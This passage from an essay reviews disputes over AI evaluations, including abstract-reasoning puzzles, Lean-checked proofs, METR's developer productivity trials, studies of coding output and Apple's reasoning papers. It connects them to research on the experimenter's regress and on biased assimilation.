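The Quanta Magazine essay contrasts the mathematical successes with research from the Santa Fe Institute that casts doubt on whether models reason. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as inside and outside. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People saw the grids as pictures, while models received them as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour. People got 73% right. At a medium setting and without tools, o3 got 77%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% and Claude Sonnet 4 60%.

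The researchers also asked for the rule in words. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gave the right answer, but it depends on number codes that the puzzle's designers assigned arbitrarily. In an invented row coded 2, 5, 8, for example, 5 is both the middle value and the second smallest. If the first two values are swapped, the row becomes 5, 2, 8 and the middle value is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

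Even the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. The comparison is a little unfair, since people saw coloured pictures and had no reason to sort the colours by number. When the models also saw pictures, their accuracy without tools fell below 7%, but a substantial share of their rules still captured the intended idea. Beger and colleagues therefore conclude that accuracy can overstate a model's ability in one format and understate it in another. This conclusion is more careful than the Quanta essay's phrase "gaming the system".

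### What a checked proof rules out

A shortcut works on a grid puzzle because the marker checks one output, which a bad rule can produce by luck. A shortcut also works on Problem 5, where a pattern in the first few cases leads to the right answer. *Proof or Bluff?* in effect tested for right answers reached for the wrong reasons. The models failed that test in 2025, and the 2026 scores come from the same kind of test.

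A formal proof leaves even less room for luck. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Lean checks that every step meets this definition, and a theorem proved for all prime numbers leaves no untested cases in which a shortcut could fail. If reasoning means producing valid steps towards a goal, as Utsho and colleagues define it, the Riemann proof contains a great deal of reasoning.

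In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the Santa Fe study, uses Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, as a warning. The horse was picking up unintended cues from its questioners, and it failed when they did not know the answer themselves. No questioner could have given Claude the proof of the Riemann hypothesis through such cues.

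Sceptics can reasonably reply that Lean checks the finished proof, not how the model found it. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of writing a flawless proof unaided is 0.9^1,000, which is effectively zero. If a checker rejects each bad step at once and the model tries again, it will complete a flawless proof after about 1,100 attempts at individual steps, even though it still gets 10% of them wrong.

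However, a checker can only confirm that a step is valid, not that it is useful. Nearly all valid steps are not useful, so someone or something has to choose the ones that are. Some of the results also came without a checker. According to Bubeck, OpenAI's model did not use Lean on the unit distance problem.

Subbarao Kambhampati, the planning researcher whose work Marcus had cited in support of Apple, thinks the models do what he calls approximate retrieval, which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his view, they absorb huge numbers of worked solutions and combine parts of them into something plausible, which is easy to verify in mathematics and programming. The essay lists several findings that fit this view. When his group replaced correct reasoning text with irrelevant text, performance on a formal task did not suffer. Researchers at New York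 University got useful results from strings of dots in place of written reasoning. Another team found that 30 to 60% of the "thinking steps" in some open models hardly affected the answer.

These findings are good reasons to distrust a model's account of how it reached an answer. They are much weaker evidence about whether the answer took reasoning, because the reasoning could be happening inside the network and not in the text. Approximate retrieval is also becoming harder to distinguish from reasoning. Torres cites a number theorist who said the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A process that can combine all of that into a new and valid proof does most of what people wanted reasoning to do, at least in mathematics.

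### Human guidance, and fields without a checker

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and then lists reasons not to generalise from it. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. This is a fair description of the proof but not of the year as a whole, because most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Marcus also criticises the proof for being 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later said this figure was a joke and put the real length at about 60,000 pages. A much shorter version, of 76,000 lines of Lean, followed within five days of the original.

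His stronger argument is that Lean and Mathlib have no counterpart in medicine or business, where nobody can check an answer line by line. Mitchell argues similarly in the Quanta essay that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust a system where checking is hard. The false statements that models claimed to prove in 2026 support both arguments, because they show that a model without a checker can be confidently wrong even in mathematics.

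The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede make a different complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. Their objection is to the proof's value for mathematicians, and it would apply equally to an unreadable proof by a human. Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. Rubinstein has started writing a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. Its 22 November draft is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

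## METR's trial of AI tools with experienced programmers

A model can do well on tests without being much help to people at work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) let 16 experienced programmers use AI tools for some of their tasks but not others. The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had saved them time.

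The researchers work for METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR is separate from the leading AI developers, but its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and it has contributed to system cards for OpenAI and Anthropic, as Willison (2025) noted. Its stated concern is catastrophic risk from AI. METR ran the trial to help track whether AI was speeding up AI research, so it had no obvious reason to want the trial to find a slowdown. Fortune reports that the result surprised the researchers. Lawrence Chan, the METR researcher who had criticised Apple's puzzles a month earlier, gave feedback on the study.

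### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The developers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had spent an average of five years on their project, and the projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each.

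On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on corrections after another developer reviewed the code.

METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. The table shows how each group expected AI to change the time per task, and what METR measured.

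| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| The developers, before starting | −24% |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
| METR's measurement | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The measured figure comes from a regression:

log T = a + bA + d log F + e

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and e is the remaining variation. A slowdown of 19% corresponds to a b of about 0.174, because exp(0.174) is about 1.19. The equation includes the forecast because some tasks are much bigger than others. The coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and without correcting for the forecast, the gap between the two averages would have been 34%.

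The interval only just excludes zero, and Becker and colleagues got a somewhat wider one when they also allowed for chance in which developers took part. The evidence that AI slowed these developers down is therefore moderate. The evidence that they misjudged its effect is much stronger, since a 20% saving is about five standard errors away from the measured result. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take were otherwise quite good, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

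### What the coin flip rules out

Random assignment kept developers from saving AI for their hardest tasks, which would have made it look slow. Differences in skill between developers can't explain the result either, because each one worked both with and without AI. And because the tasks were fixed in advance, nobody could appear more productive by splitting one job into several.

The developers knew when they could use AI, and some said that being in an experiment led them to overuse it. They may also have done more work per task with AI, which could explain the slowdown. With AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast a task would take, though that difference could be due to chance, and longer code does not always do more. However, METR found that the developers who reported expanding their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation.

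Other checks gave similar results. Screen recordings showed a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports on the same tasks. Among developers who finished all their randomized tasks, excluding any they deliberately dropped, the slowdown was 21%. The recordings also showed three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 tasks. In about a sixth of the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, the developer never prompted a model, so strictly speaking the trial measured the effect of allowing AI use.

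Although the trial used random assignment, its 16 developers do not necessarily represent all programmers. They knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. It could be very useful on unfamiliar work. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. On tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

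Becker and colleagues investigated 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects, and evidence against six, but had too little data to be sure about any single cause. They also warned readers against drawing certain conclusions, including that AI fails to speed up most developers or that it would not soon speed up the developers in the trial.

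### "I told you so"

Capability sceptics welcomed the result, although METR had called it a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. A blogger who wrote about *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* saw "plenty of 'I told you so'" as the paper spread. An academic at Bucknell University shared the news story *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster* and wanted it in the news feeds of chief executives who hoped to replace their staff with AI. *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025) quotes METR's description of the result as a snapshot next to a line by the reporter Thomas Claburn, who wrote that the tools had led developers to hallucinate, much as AI models do.

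METR (2025) had worried about this kind of reading, partly because it had recently published research showing that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. The tasks in the trial were about that long, so the two findings seemed to conflict. Differences in scoring may partly explain this. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. They often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because it lacked tests or was badly formatted. Such code would pass benchmarks that only check whether it works, but the developers in the trial had to fix it.

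The blogger who noticed the gloating objected that the sample was small, the setting was unusual, and the result contradicted a month of personal experience with AI-assisted coding. METR had already acknowledged the first two points. The objection from personal experience is weak, because the developers in the trial also felt faster even though they were slower.

Others thought the developers lacked practice. Quentin Anthony, who took part in the trial, said that programmers need to learn the pitfalls of language models, and he advised starting new chats often and limiting the time spent on them (The Decoder, 2025). Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. METR saw no improvement over the first 50 hours of use, but the one developer with more experience than that was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience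 and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, so the two together showed roughly no gain, though two people are too few to settle whether practice helps.

One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, found the slowdown quite plausible for those tasks and models, and objected mainly to how other people would interpret it. Steve Newman's article in the newsletter Second Thoughts also stayed close to the evidence and described the developers as one group that AI tools were not yet serving. METR thanks Newman in its paper for his close review and support, so he was not a detached reader.

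METR itself also raised the objection that programmers who depended on AI might refuse to join a study that took it away for half their tasks. Nobody mentioned this during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that they would probably not take part again for that reason.

### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) but judged them unreliable.

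| Developers | Data from | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speed-up of about the same size. The two estimates are about 2.3 standard errors apart if treated as independent, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. But the second estimate did not include six of the original developers, and the tasks had also changed.

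More developers now refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment even harder. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

The coin flip doesn't prevent this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, METR will measure no saving.

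Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR (2026) concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates likely understated the benefit. It called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

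People have misread this result in opposite directions. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) responds to posts claiming that METR had now shown an 18% productivity boost, although the interval around that estimate includes zero. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for returning developers as essentially unchanged, although it had switched from a slowdown to a speed-up.

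An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, illustrates how much the missing tasks and developers could bias the result. METR's data showed an overall speed-up of about 6%. The reanalysis adjusted for the missing tasks and developers, using values deliberately chosen to favour AI, and got 20%, which is not a better estimate of the speed-up.

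METR has considered randomly assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks. But even fewer enthusiasts would agree to work entirely without AI, and the estimates would be less precise. METR has also tried cheaper methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group. METR treats such answers with caution because the developers in its first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

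### A company that set out to double its output

The two METR trials measured time per task. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead counted pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. It studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

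Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. If a developer worked the same hours on changes of the same size, 1.46 times the output would mean about 32% less time per change. By the same conversion, METR's first trial found that output with AI was 1/1.19, or about 0.84, times the normal level.

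Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. Productive people may use AI more. Two methods that compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted gave average gains of just 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 0.05 level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

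The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. He and colleagues consider this consistent with the slowdown METR found in mature code. The result supports the idea that AI helps less in mature code, but it is not evidence that AI slows people down. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

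The company's extra output strained code review. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure would miss many defects. The company had no limits on spending for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their result as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

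### Code written and software released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. They then measured output at several stages, from commits (saved batches of changes) to finished releases.

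Developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in code review across 718 companies.

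Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, the standard formula for this is

Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished output, X is the amount of code and H is human effort at the next stage. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the human effort has not changed.

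This study is observational too. People may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy project, and matching on earlier activity only partly corrects for that. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters' output was already growing faster than other people's before they adopted the tools, which eases this concern. The data leave out much of the software that companies write for internal use, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly.

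The three sets of results are compatible. AI can lead to far more code and somewhat more finished software across GitHub, and still have slowed down 16 experts in early 2025 on projects they knew well. Only METR's first trial tested whether people finish a given task sooner with AI, and the tools it used are now long out of date.

### How far a sound result reaches

The argument over METR's first trial was mostly about whether the result holds for other people, projects and tools. Few critics denied that the developers had been slower. Sean Goedecke, who had disliked *The Illusion of Thinking* for its choice of puzzles, praised the trial in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, partly because METR had used current tools.

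Showing that a test is unsound can invalidate its result. Once critics had shown that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution, the models' failures on them no longer counted. The objection that most programmers work on newer code leaves METR's 19% slowdown intact but limits how widely it applies. A computer can check whether a puzzle has a solution, but finding out whether AI slows down other programmers requires studying them. The contrast between old and new projects in He and colleagues' data is evidence of this kind.

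The objection that a result doesn't generalise is more damaging when the researchers claimed more. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers, so another model's success at River Crossing counted against them. METR had said in its paper that newer tools might well speed up the same developers, so its second trial, which pointed that way, did not contradict the first. It did undercut people who had cited the first trial as proof that AI coding tools don't work.

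The distinction is less clear for skill. If the developers used Cursor badly, the trial was a poor test of what the tools could do for expert users, just as a low output limit makes for a poor test of a model. It was still a fair test of what experienced programmers got from the tools after basic training, which is closer to what METR wanted to know. The second trial is a harder case. Its random assignment was still fair, but developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and METR decided that an estimate for the remaining tasks was a poor guide even to the participants' own productivity.

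## Why independence did not settle these disputes

The critics in these disputes objected to the tests. They could not complain that a developer had evaluated its own models, because none of the evaluators worked for a company whose models they tested.

| Case | Evaluator's ties | Claim in dispute | Main objection | What the researchers conceded | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers in school maths (2024) | Apple, which sells AI products | High GSM8K scores show reasoning | Most drops could be chance, and the new sums were harder | Results not significant under the critics' assumptions | A rerun found significant drops in 8 of 20 models, partly due to larger numbers |
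| Irrelevant clauses (2024) | Apple | Models understand the problems they solve | A sensible reader might use the extra clause | No public concession | Drops of 0 to 2 points on clauses screened for ambiguity |
| Tower of Hanoi (2025) | Apple | Reasoning models can reason through long problems | The largest solutions exceeded the output limit | Removed puzzles above 12 disks | Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed at about 8 disks, but a voting system solved 20 |
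| River Crossing (2025) | Apple | Same | Puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution | Removed them | Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the three-pair puzzle that Claude had failed |
| Olympiad proofs (2025) | ETH Zurich and INSAIT | Top scores on final-answer contests show rigorous mathematics | Low token limit and models that soon became outdated | Six problems cannot rank similar models | The best USAMO score rose from under 5% to 98% in 14 months |
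| Programmers' speed (2025) | METR, which has contributed to OpenAI and Anthropic system cards | AI tools speed up experienced programmers | Sixteen experts on familiar code are not typical | Stated this limit in the original paper | A second trial pointed towards a speed-up, but METR judged it unreliable |

An evaluator's employer has no bearing on whether six pairs can cross a river in a boat that holds three. Some critics were also as independent as the people they criticised. Khan and colleagues, for example, who objected to Apple's ban on code, work for a drug company.

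### Faulty items, statistics, definitions and generalisation

The objections were of four kinds, and a single study could attract several of them.

Critics won the argument about faulty items in River Crossing within days, because whether a puzzle has a solution is a mathematical fact that readers could check without trusting Lawsen, Chan or Apple. The argument over whether GSM-NoOp's items are faulty remains open, because no proof can show whether a sensible reader would use a remark about small kiwis.

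In the statistical dispute over changed numbers, the two sides exchanged papers, but neither persuaded the other. A third group then moved the argument forward with new data and a regression that addressed both sides' stated complaints.

More data cannot settle a dispute about what counts as reasoning. Two people can agree that a model knew the method for Tower of Hanoi and made an illegal move around the fortieth step, and still disagree about whether it failed to reason. Such disputes narrowed only where both sides had accepted a definition beforehand. In the argument over school maths, both sides agreed that arithmetic was not the ability in question, so Phi-2's recovery when a computer did the sums counted in the critics' favour. In the argument over puzzles, the two sides had not agreed whether carrying out the moves was part of reasoning.

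Newer models and further experiments answered many of the questions about generalisation. They most weakened the broadest claim, the suggestion by Shojaee and colleagues that reasoning models as a class might face fundamental barriers. METR had written only about the models of early 2025, and the olympiad researchers had mostly done the same, so later results did not contradict them.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

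If a model solves a problem without being given the answer or a shortcut, it has the ability to solve it. But failure only shows that the ability is missing if the prompts, tools and settings were good enough to bring it out. Chan noticed that models seemed to do much better on the three-pair river puzzle when the travellers were jealous husbands and their wives, so a tester who had used only actors and agents would have underestimated them.

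Repeated failures can still be good evidence. The failure at 8 disks recurred when researchers supplied the algorithm, and again when they asked a different model for a few moves at a time. Each repetition ruled out one possible explanation. But a voting system and a short program both avoided the failure, so even this well-tested result depended on the conditions.

The asymmetry applies to claims about what a model can do at all. For claims about reliability, failures are direct evidence, and one success proves very little. A hospital that wants to use a model, for example, needs to know how often it fails. Some of the dispute over Tower of Hanoi, including Colin Fraser's argument, came from confusing these two kinds of claims.

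The most serious use of the weaker kind of evidence is in tests for dangerous capabilities, where the reassuring result is that the model failed. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts to help someone break into a computer network. A tester who makes 25 attempts has a 28% chance (0.95^25) of seeing no success, while a criminal who makes 100 has a 99.4% chance of at least one. This assumes that the tester is as good at prompting as the criminal. If the criminal has better tools, the tester's result is even more misleading.

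The faults that critics found in Apple's puzzles would do more harm in a safety test. A low output limit or a ban on code made models look weak at Tower of Hanoi, and the same settings could make a dangerous model look safe. An impossible task would guarantee a score of zero, which would be falsely reassuring. A developer also has less reason to look for such faults when a low score allows it to release its model. Anyone who thought Apple tested Claude unfairly should hold a tester who reports that a model cannot do harm to at least the same standard.

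### The experimenter's regress

A negative result is convincing only if one knows the test could have detected a positive one. The sociologist Harry Collins found that physicists had the same difficulty with gravitational waves. In the 1960s Joseph Weber built heavy metal bars that were supposed to vibrate when a wave passed, and he reported detections. Other physicists built their own bars and detected nothing. Their results counted against Weber only if their detectors worked. The obvious way to check was to see whether the detectors picked up waves, but the physicists disagreed about whether there were any waves to detect.

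Collins (2016) argues in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that repeating an experiment cannot by itself show whether a phenomenon is real, because one cannot tell whether it was repeated adequately. A good test is one that gives the right result, and nobody knows the right result yet. Collins made this argument in 1975 and later called it the experimenter's regress.

Judgements about AI tests can be circular. People who are sure that models reason see a test that models fail as a set of trick questions, while those who are sure that models don't reason see a test that models pass as contaminated.

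Physicists tried to break the circle by calibrating their detectors. They gave the bars electrical pulses of known strength and compared how well different detectors picked them up. Collins argues in *Changing Order* (1985) that this need not have ended the dispute, since Weber could have denied that a pulse resembles a gravitational wave and held out for longer. But by about 1975, Collins writes in *Gravity's Ghost* (2011), nobody except Weber believed that he had seen the waves. Weber, who died in 2000, never changed his mind.

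Scholars disagree about how much weight to give the regress. *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, a philosophical study of how physicists justify such decisions, tries to avoid strong social constructivism, roughly the view that social agreement and not evidence decides which results stand. The AI cases give some support to each view. Running a simple search program on the river puzzles would have been a kind of calibration, and would have exposed the impossible ones regardless of anyone's view of language models. The olympiad test passed its calibration later, when better models scored well under the same marking scheme. For GSM-NoOp, the natural calibration would be to give the questions to people. Without that, readers tend to judge the clauses by whether they think the models' answers were reasonable, which is the circularity Collins described.

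A program that solves a puzzle shows that the task is possible, but not that it measures reasoning. Similarly, an electrical pulse could not show that a bar detector would respond to a gravitational wave. Calibration is therefore good at finding faulty test items but does little to settle disagreements over definitions.

### Biased assimilation

Psychology offers a less flattering explanation in biased assimilation, the tendency to find evidence more convincing when it supports what one already believes. Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the classic experiment in 1979, and Guess and Coppock (2020) describe its design in detail as part of their replication.

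The psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states changed their laws, and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which method went with which result. After seeing each result, the students read a description of the method and criticisms of it, then rated how well the researchers had done the study on a scale from −8 to 8.

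| Rating of how well the study was done | In favour, 1979 (24 people) | Against, 1979 (24) | In favour, replication (50) | Against, replication (68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| Difference | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought that the study they agreed with was the better one, and an online sample in 2014 did the same. By the end of the original experiment, supporters also reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

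Much of that movement appeared after the students had read about the methods. When opponents of the death penalty knew only that a study had found deterrence, they reported moving 0.4 points towards supporting it. After reading about the study's methods and what critics said, they reported having moved 0.9 points away. The criticism gave them grounds to reject a result that had at first swayed them somewhat. Readers of the Apple puzzle study were in a similar position, since the objections came out within days of the paper.

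Students judging a question outside their field may be a poor guide to how researchers behave. Koehler (1993) ran two experiments with people trained in science. One used 297 advanced graduate students. In the other, Koehler asked scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception to assess a made-up report of a telepathy experiment. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post on parapsychology, Koehler mailed 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. Each report described either good or bad methods, such as stronger or weaker separation of the sender and receiver, and either a positive or a negative result.

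Both camps gave higher ratings to reports whose results they agreed with. The sceptics did so somewhat more, but the difference between the camps was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Judging by the reply rates, about 39 sceptics took part, or roughly ten for each of the four main versions of the report. That is too few to show which camp was more biased. In both experiments the effect was larger for general judgements of a study than for specific analytical ones. If that holds for AI, people should disagree more about whether an Apple paper is good science than about whether a particular puzzle has a solution, and on the whole they did.

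### How far people really move apart

A reader can dislike a study's methods and still shift a little towards its conclusion. Guess and Coppock point out that the 1979 experiment could not measure such shifts properly, because every student saw the same mixture of evidence and there was no control group. The students also reported their own change of mind. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found that people became more polarised.

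*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* reports three experiments in which nearly 4,000 people were randomly assigned to different evidence on gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty. Of the 24 estimated effects on supporters and opponents, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. If independent coin tosses had decided the directions, 23 or more would have matched the evidence less than twice in a million tries. In the death penalty experiment, people who read two studies against deterrence and people who read two in favour differed by about one point on a seven-point scale, among supporters and opponents alike.

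*Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight mistakes in the published article, including wrong participant counts and one table printed in place of another. None of them changes a conclusion. People also found errors in both Apple papers, but finding an error does not by itself show what it affects.

Other studies agree that polarisation happens but is uncommon. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that some apparent polarisation comes from people with no opinion forming a moderate one. *Contested science* (Said, Fischer and Anders, 2021) gave 354 people equal amounts of evidence for and against human-caused climate change and the benefits of nanotechnology. Only 11.9% became more extreme about climate change and 8.8% about nanotechnology, and the average opinion on both moved towards the middle.

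These participants had little at stake, unlike a professor who has predicted the failure of neural networks for 27 years or an engineer who builds them. In *When the Shot Backfires*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2025) tested people with more at stake. They gave 1,576 participants research summaries on whether violent video games cause aggression. People who played little or not at all shifted their views toward the evidence, but heavy players did not. The heaviest players who read that games increase aggression ended up believing that games reduce it. Guess and Coppock had noted that their own design could prove a backlash but not rule one out, since a few people may react against evidence even when the average person follows it.

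Nobody appears to have measured how either Apple paper changed anyone's beliefs. The reactions on record come from people who chose to write about the papers, and they were probably more certain than most. Koehler's method would suit this question well. One could send AI researchers the same account of a puzzle experiment, tell half of them that the models failed and half that they succeeded, and ask everyone to rate the experiment's method.

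### Why reasonable people might judge a test differently

Even if such an experiment found a difference, it would not prove that anyone was irrational. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, considers two people who disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder and then read the same mixed evidence. Each looks harder at the studies that seem wrong to them, and so finds more flaws in those studies. They end up with different evidence, and each can reasonably believe what their own evidence supports.

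People can also differ reasonably over a flaw that neither has found yet. In an invented example, a proponent is 90% sure that models can reason and a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance. Both give a new test an even chance of being sound. If the test is sound, a model that can reason will fail it 10% of the time and one that can't will fail it 90% of the time. If the test is faulty, every model fails it 90% of the time. The model fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives these results:

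| | Proponent | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Models can reason, before the test | 90% | 20% |
| Models can reason, after the failure | 83% | 12% |
| The test is sound, before | 50% | 50% |
| The test is sound, after | 17% | 45% |

The proponent expected a sound test to produce a failure only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), so a failure gives the proponent reason to suspect the test. The sceptic expected a failure 74% of the time and sees little reason to suspect it. They began with the same opinion of the test and now disagree about it, although both reasoned correctly from the same result. Both moved towards the sceptical conclusion, much as participants in Guess and Coppock's experiments shifted their views in the direction of the evidence but continued to disagree.

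Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, go further and identify cases in which two people should move in opposite directions on the main question after seeing the same data. This does not excuse all polarisation. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, notes that under standard Bayesian assumptions, polarisation that people can predict must be irrational, because anyone who expects to become more certain later should already be more certain now. Dorst argues that predictable polarisation can be rational, but has to give up those assumptions to do so.

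The best way to tell bias from reasonable disagreement is to see whether people keep the same standards when the results change. Both sides of the AI disputes had lapses. For example, the Apple team treated slips in arithmetic differently from slips in moving disks, and Lawsen reported high accuracy without giving a figure. Having different evidence doesn't excuse these lapses. But Goedecke rejected one sceptical study and praised another because of their methods. Bias and reasonable disagreement probably both played a part, and nobody can say how much each contributed without an experiment like Koehler's.

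### What better procedures would have changed

Releasing the test questions would have done the most to settle the dispute over GSM-NoOp. A few readers could check the clauses in 100 templates in an afternoon. Published questions end up in training data, so a team might release them only after finishing its tests, or keep some back for later. Publishing every model answer would also have helped with the puzzles, since outsiders still cannot tell how many models refused to write out a long list or recognised an impossible crossing.

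*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* began as a joke, but it ends with four useful recommendations. One is to check that a puzzle has a solution before testing models on it. This would have taken the Apple team almost no effort, and the sceptics would have benefited most. In the invented example above, if both readers had known the test was sound, the same failure would have cut the proponent's confidence from 90% to 50%, instead of to 83%. A solvability check alone would not have that large an effect, because a solvable puzzle can be a poor test in other ways. But each fault that a team rules out in advance gives critics one less reason to dismiss the result.

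The comment also recommends accepting solutions in more than one form. If the Apple team had graded both a list of moves and a program, it could have reported that models knew the method but could not carry it out, a conclusion both sides could have accepted.

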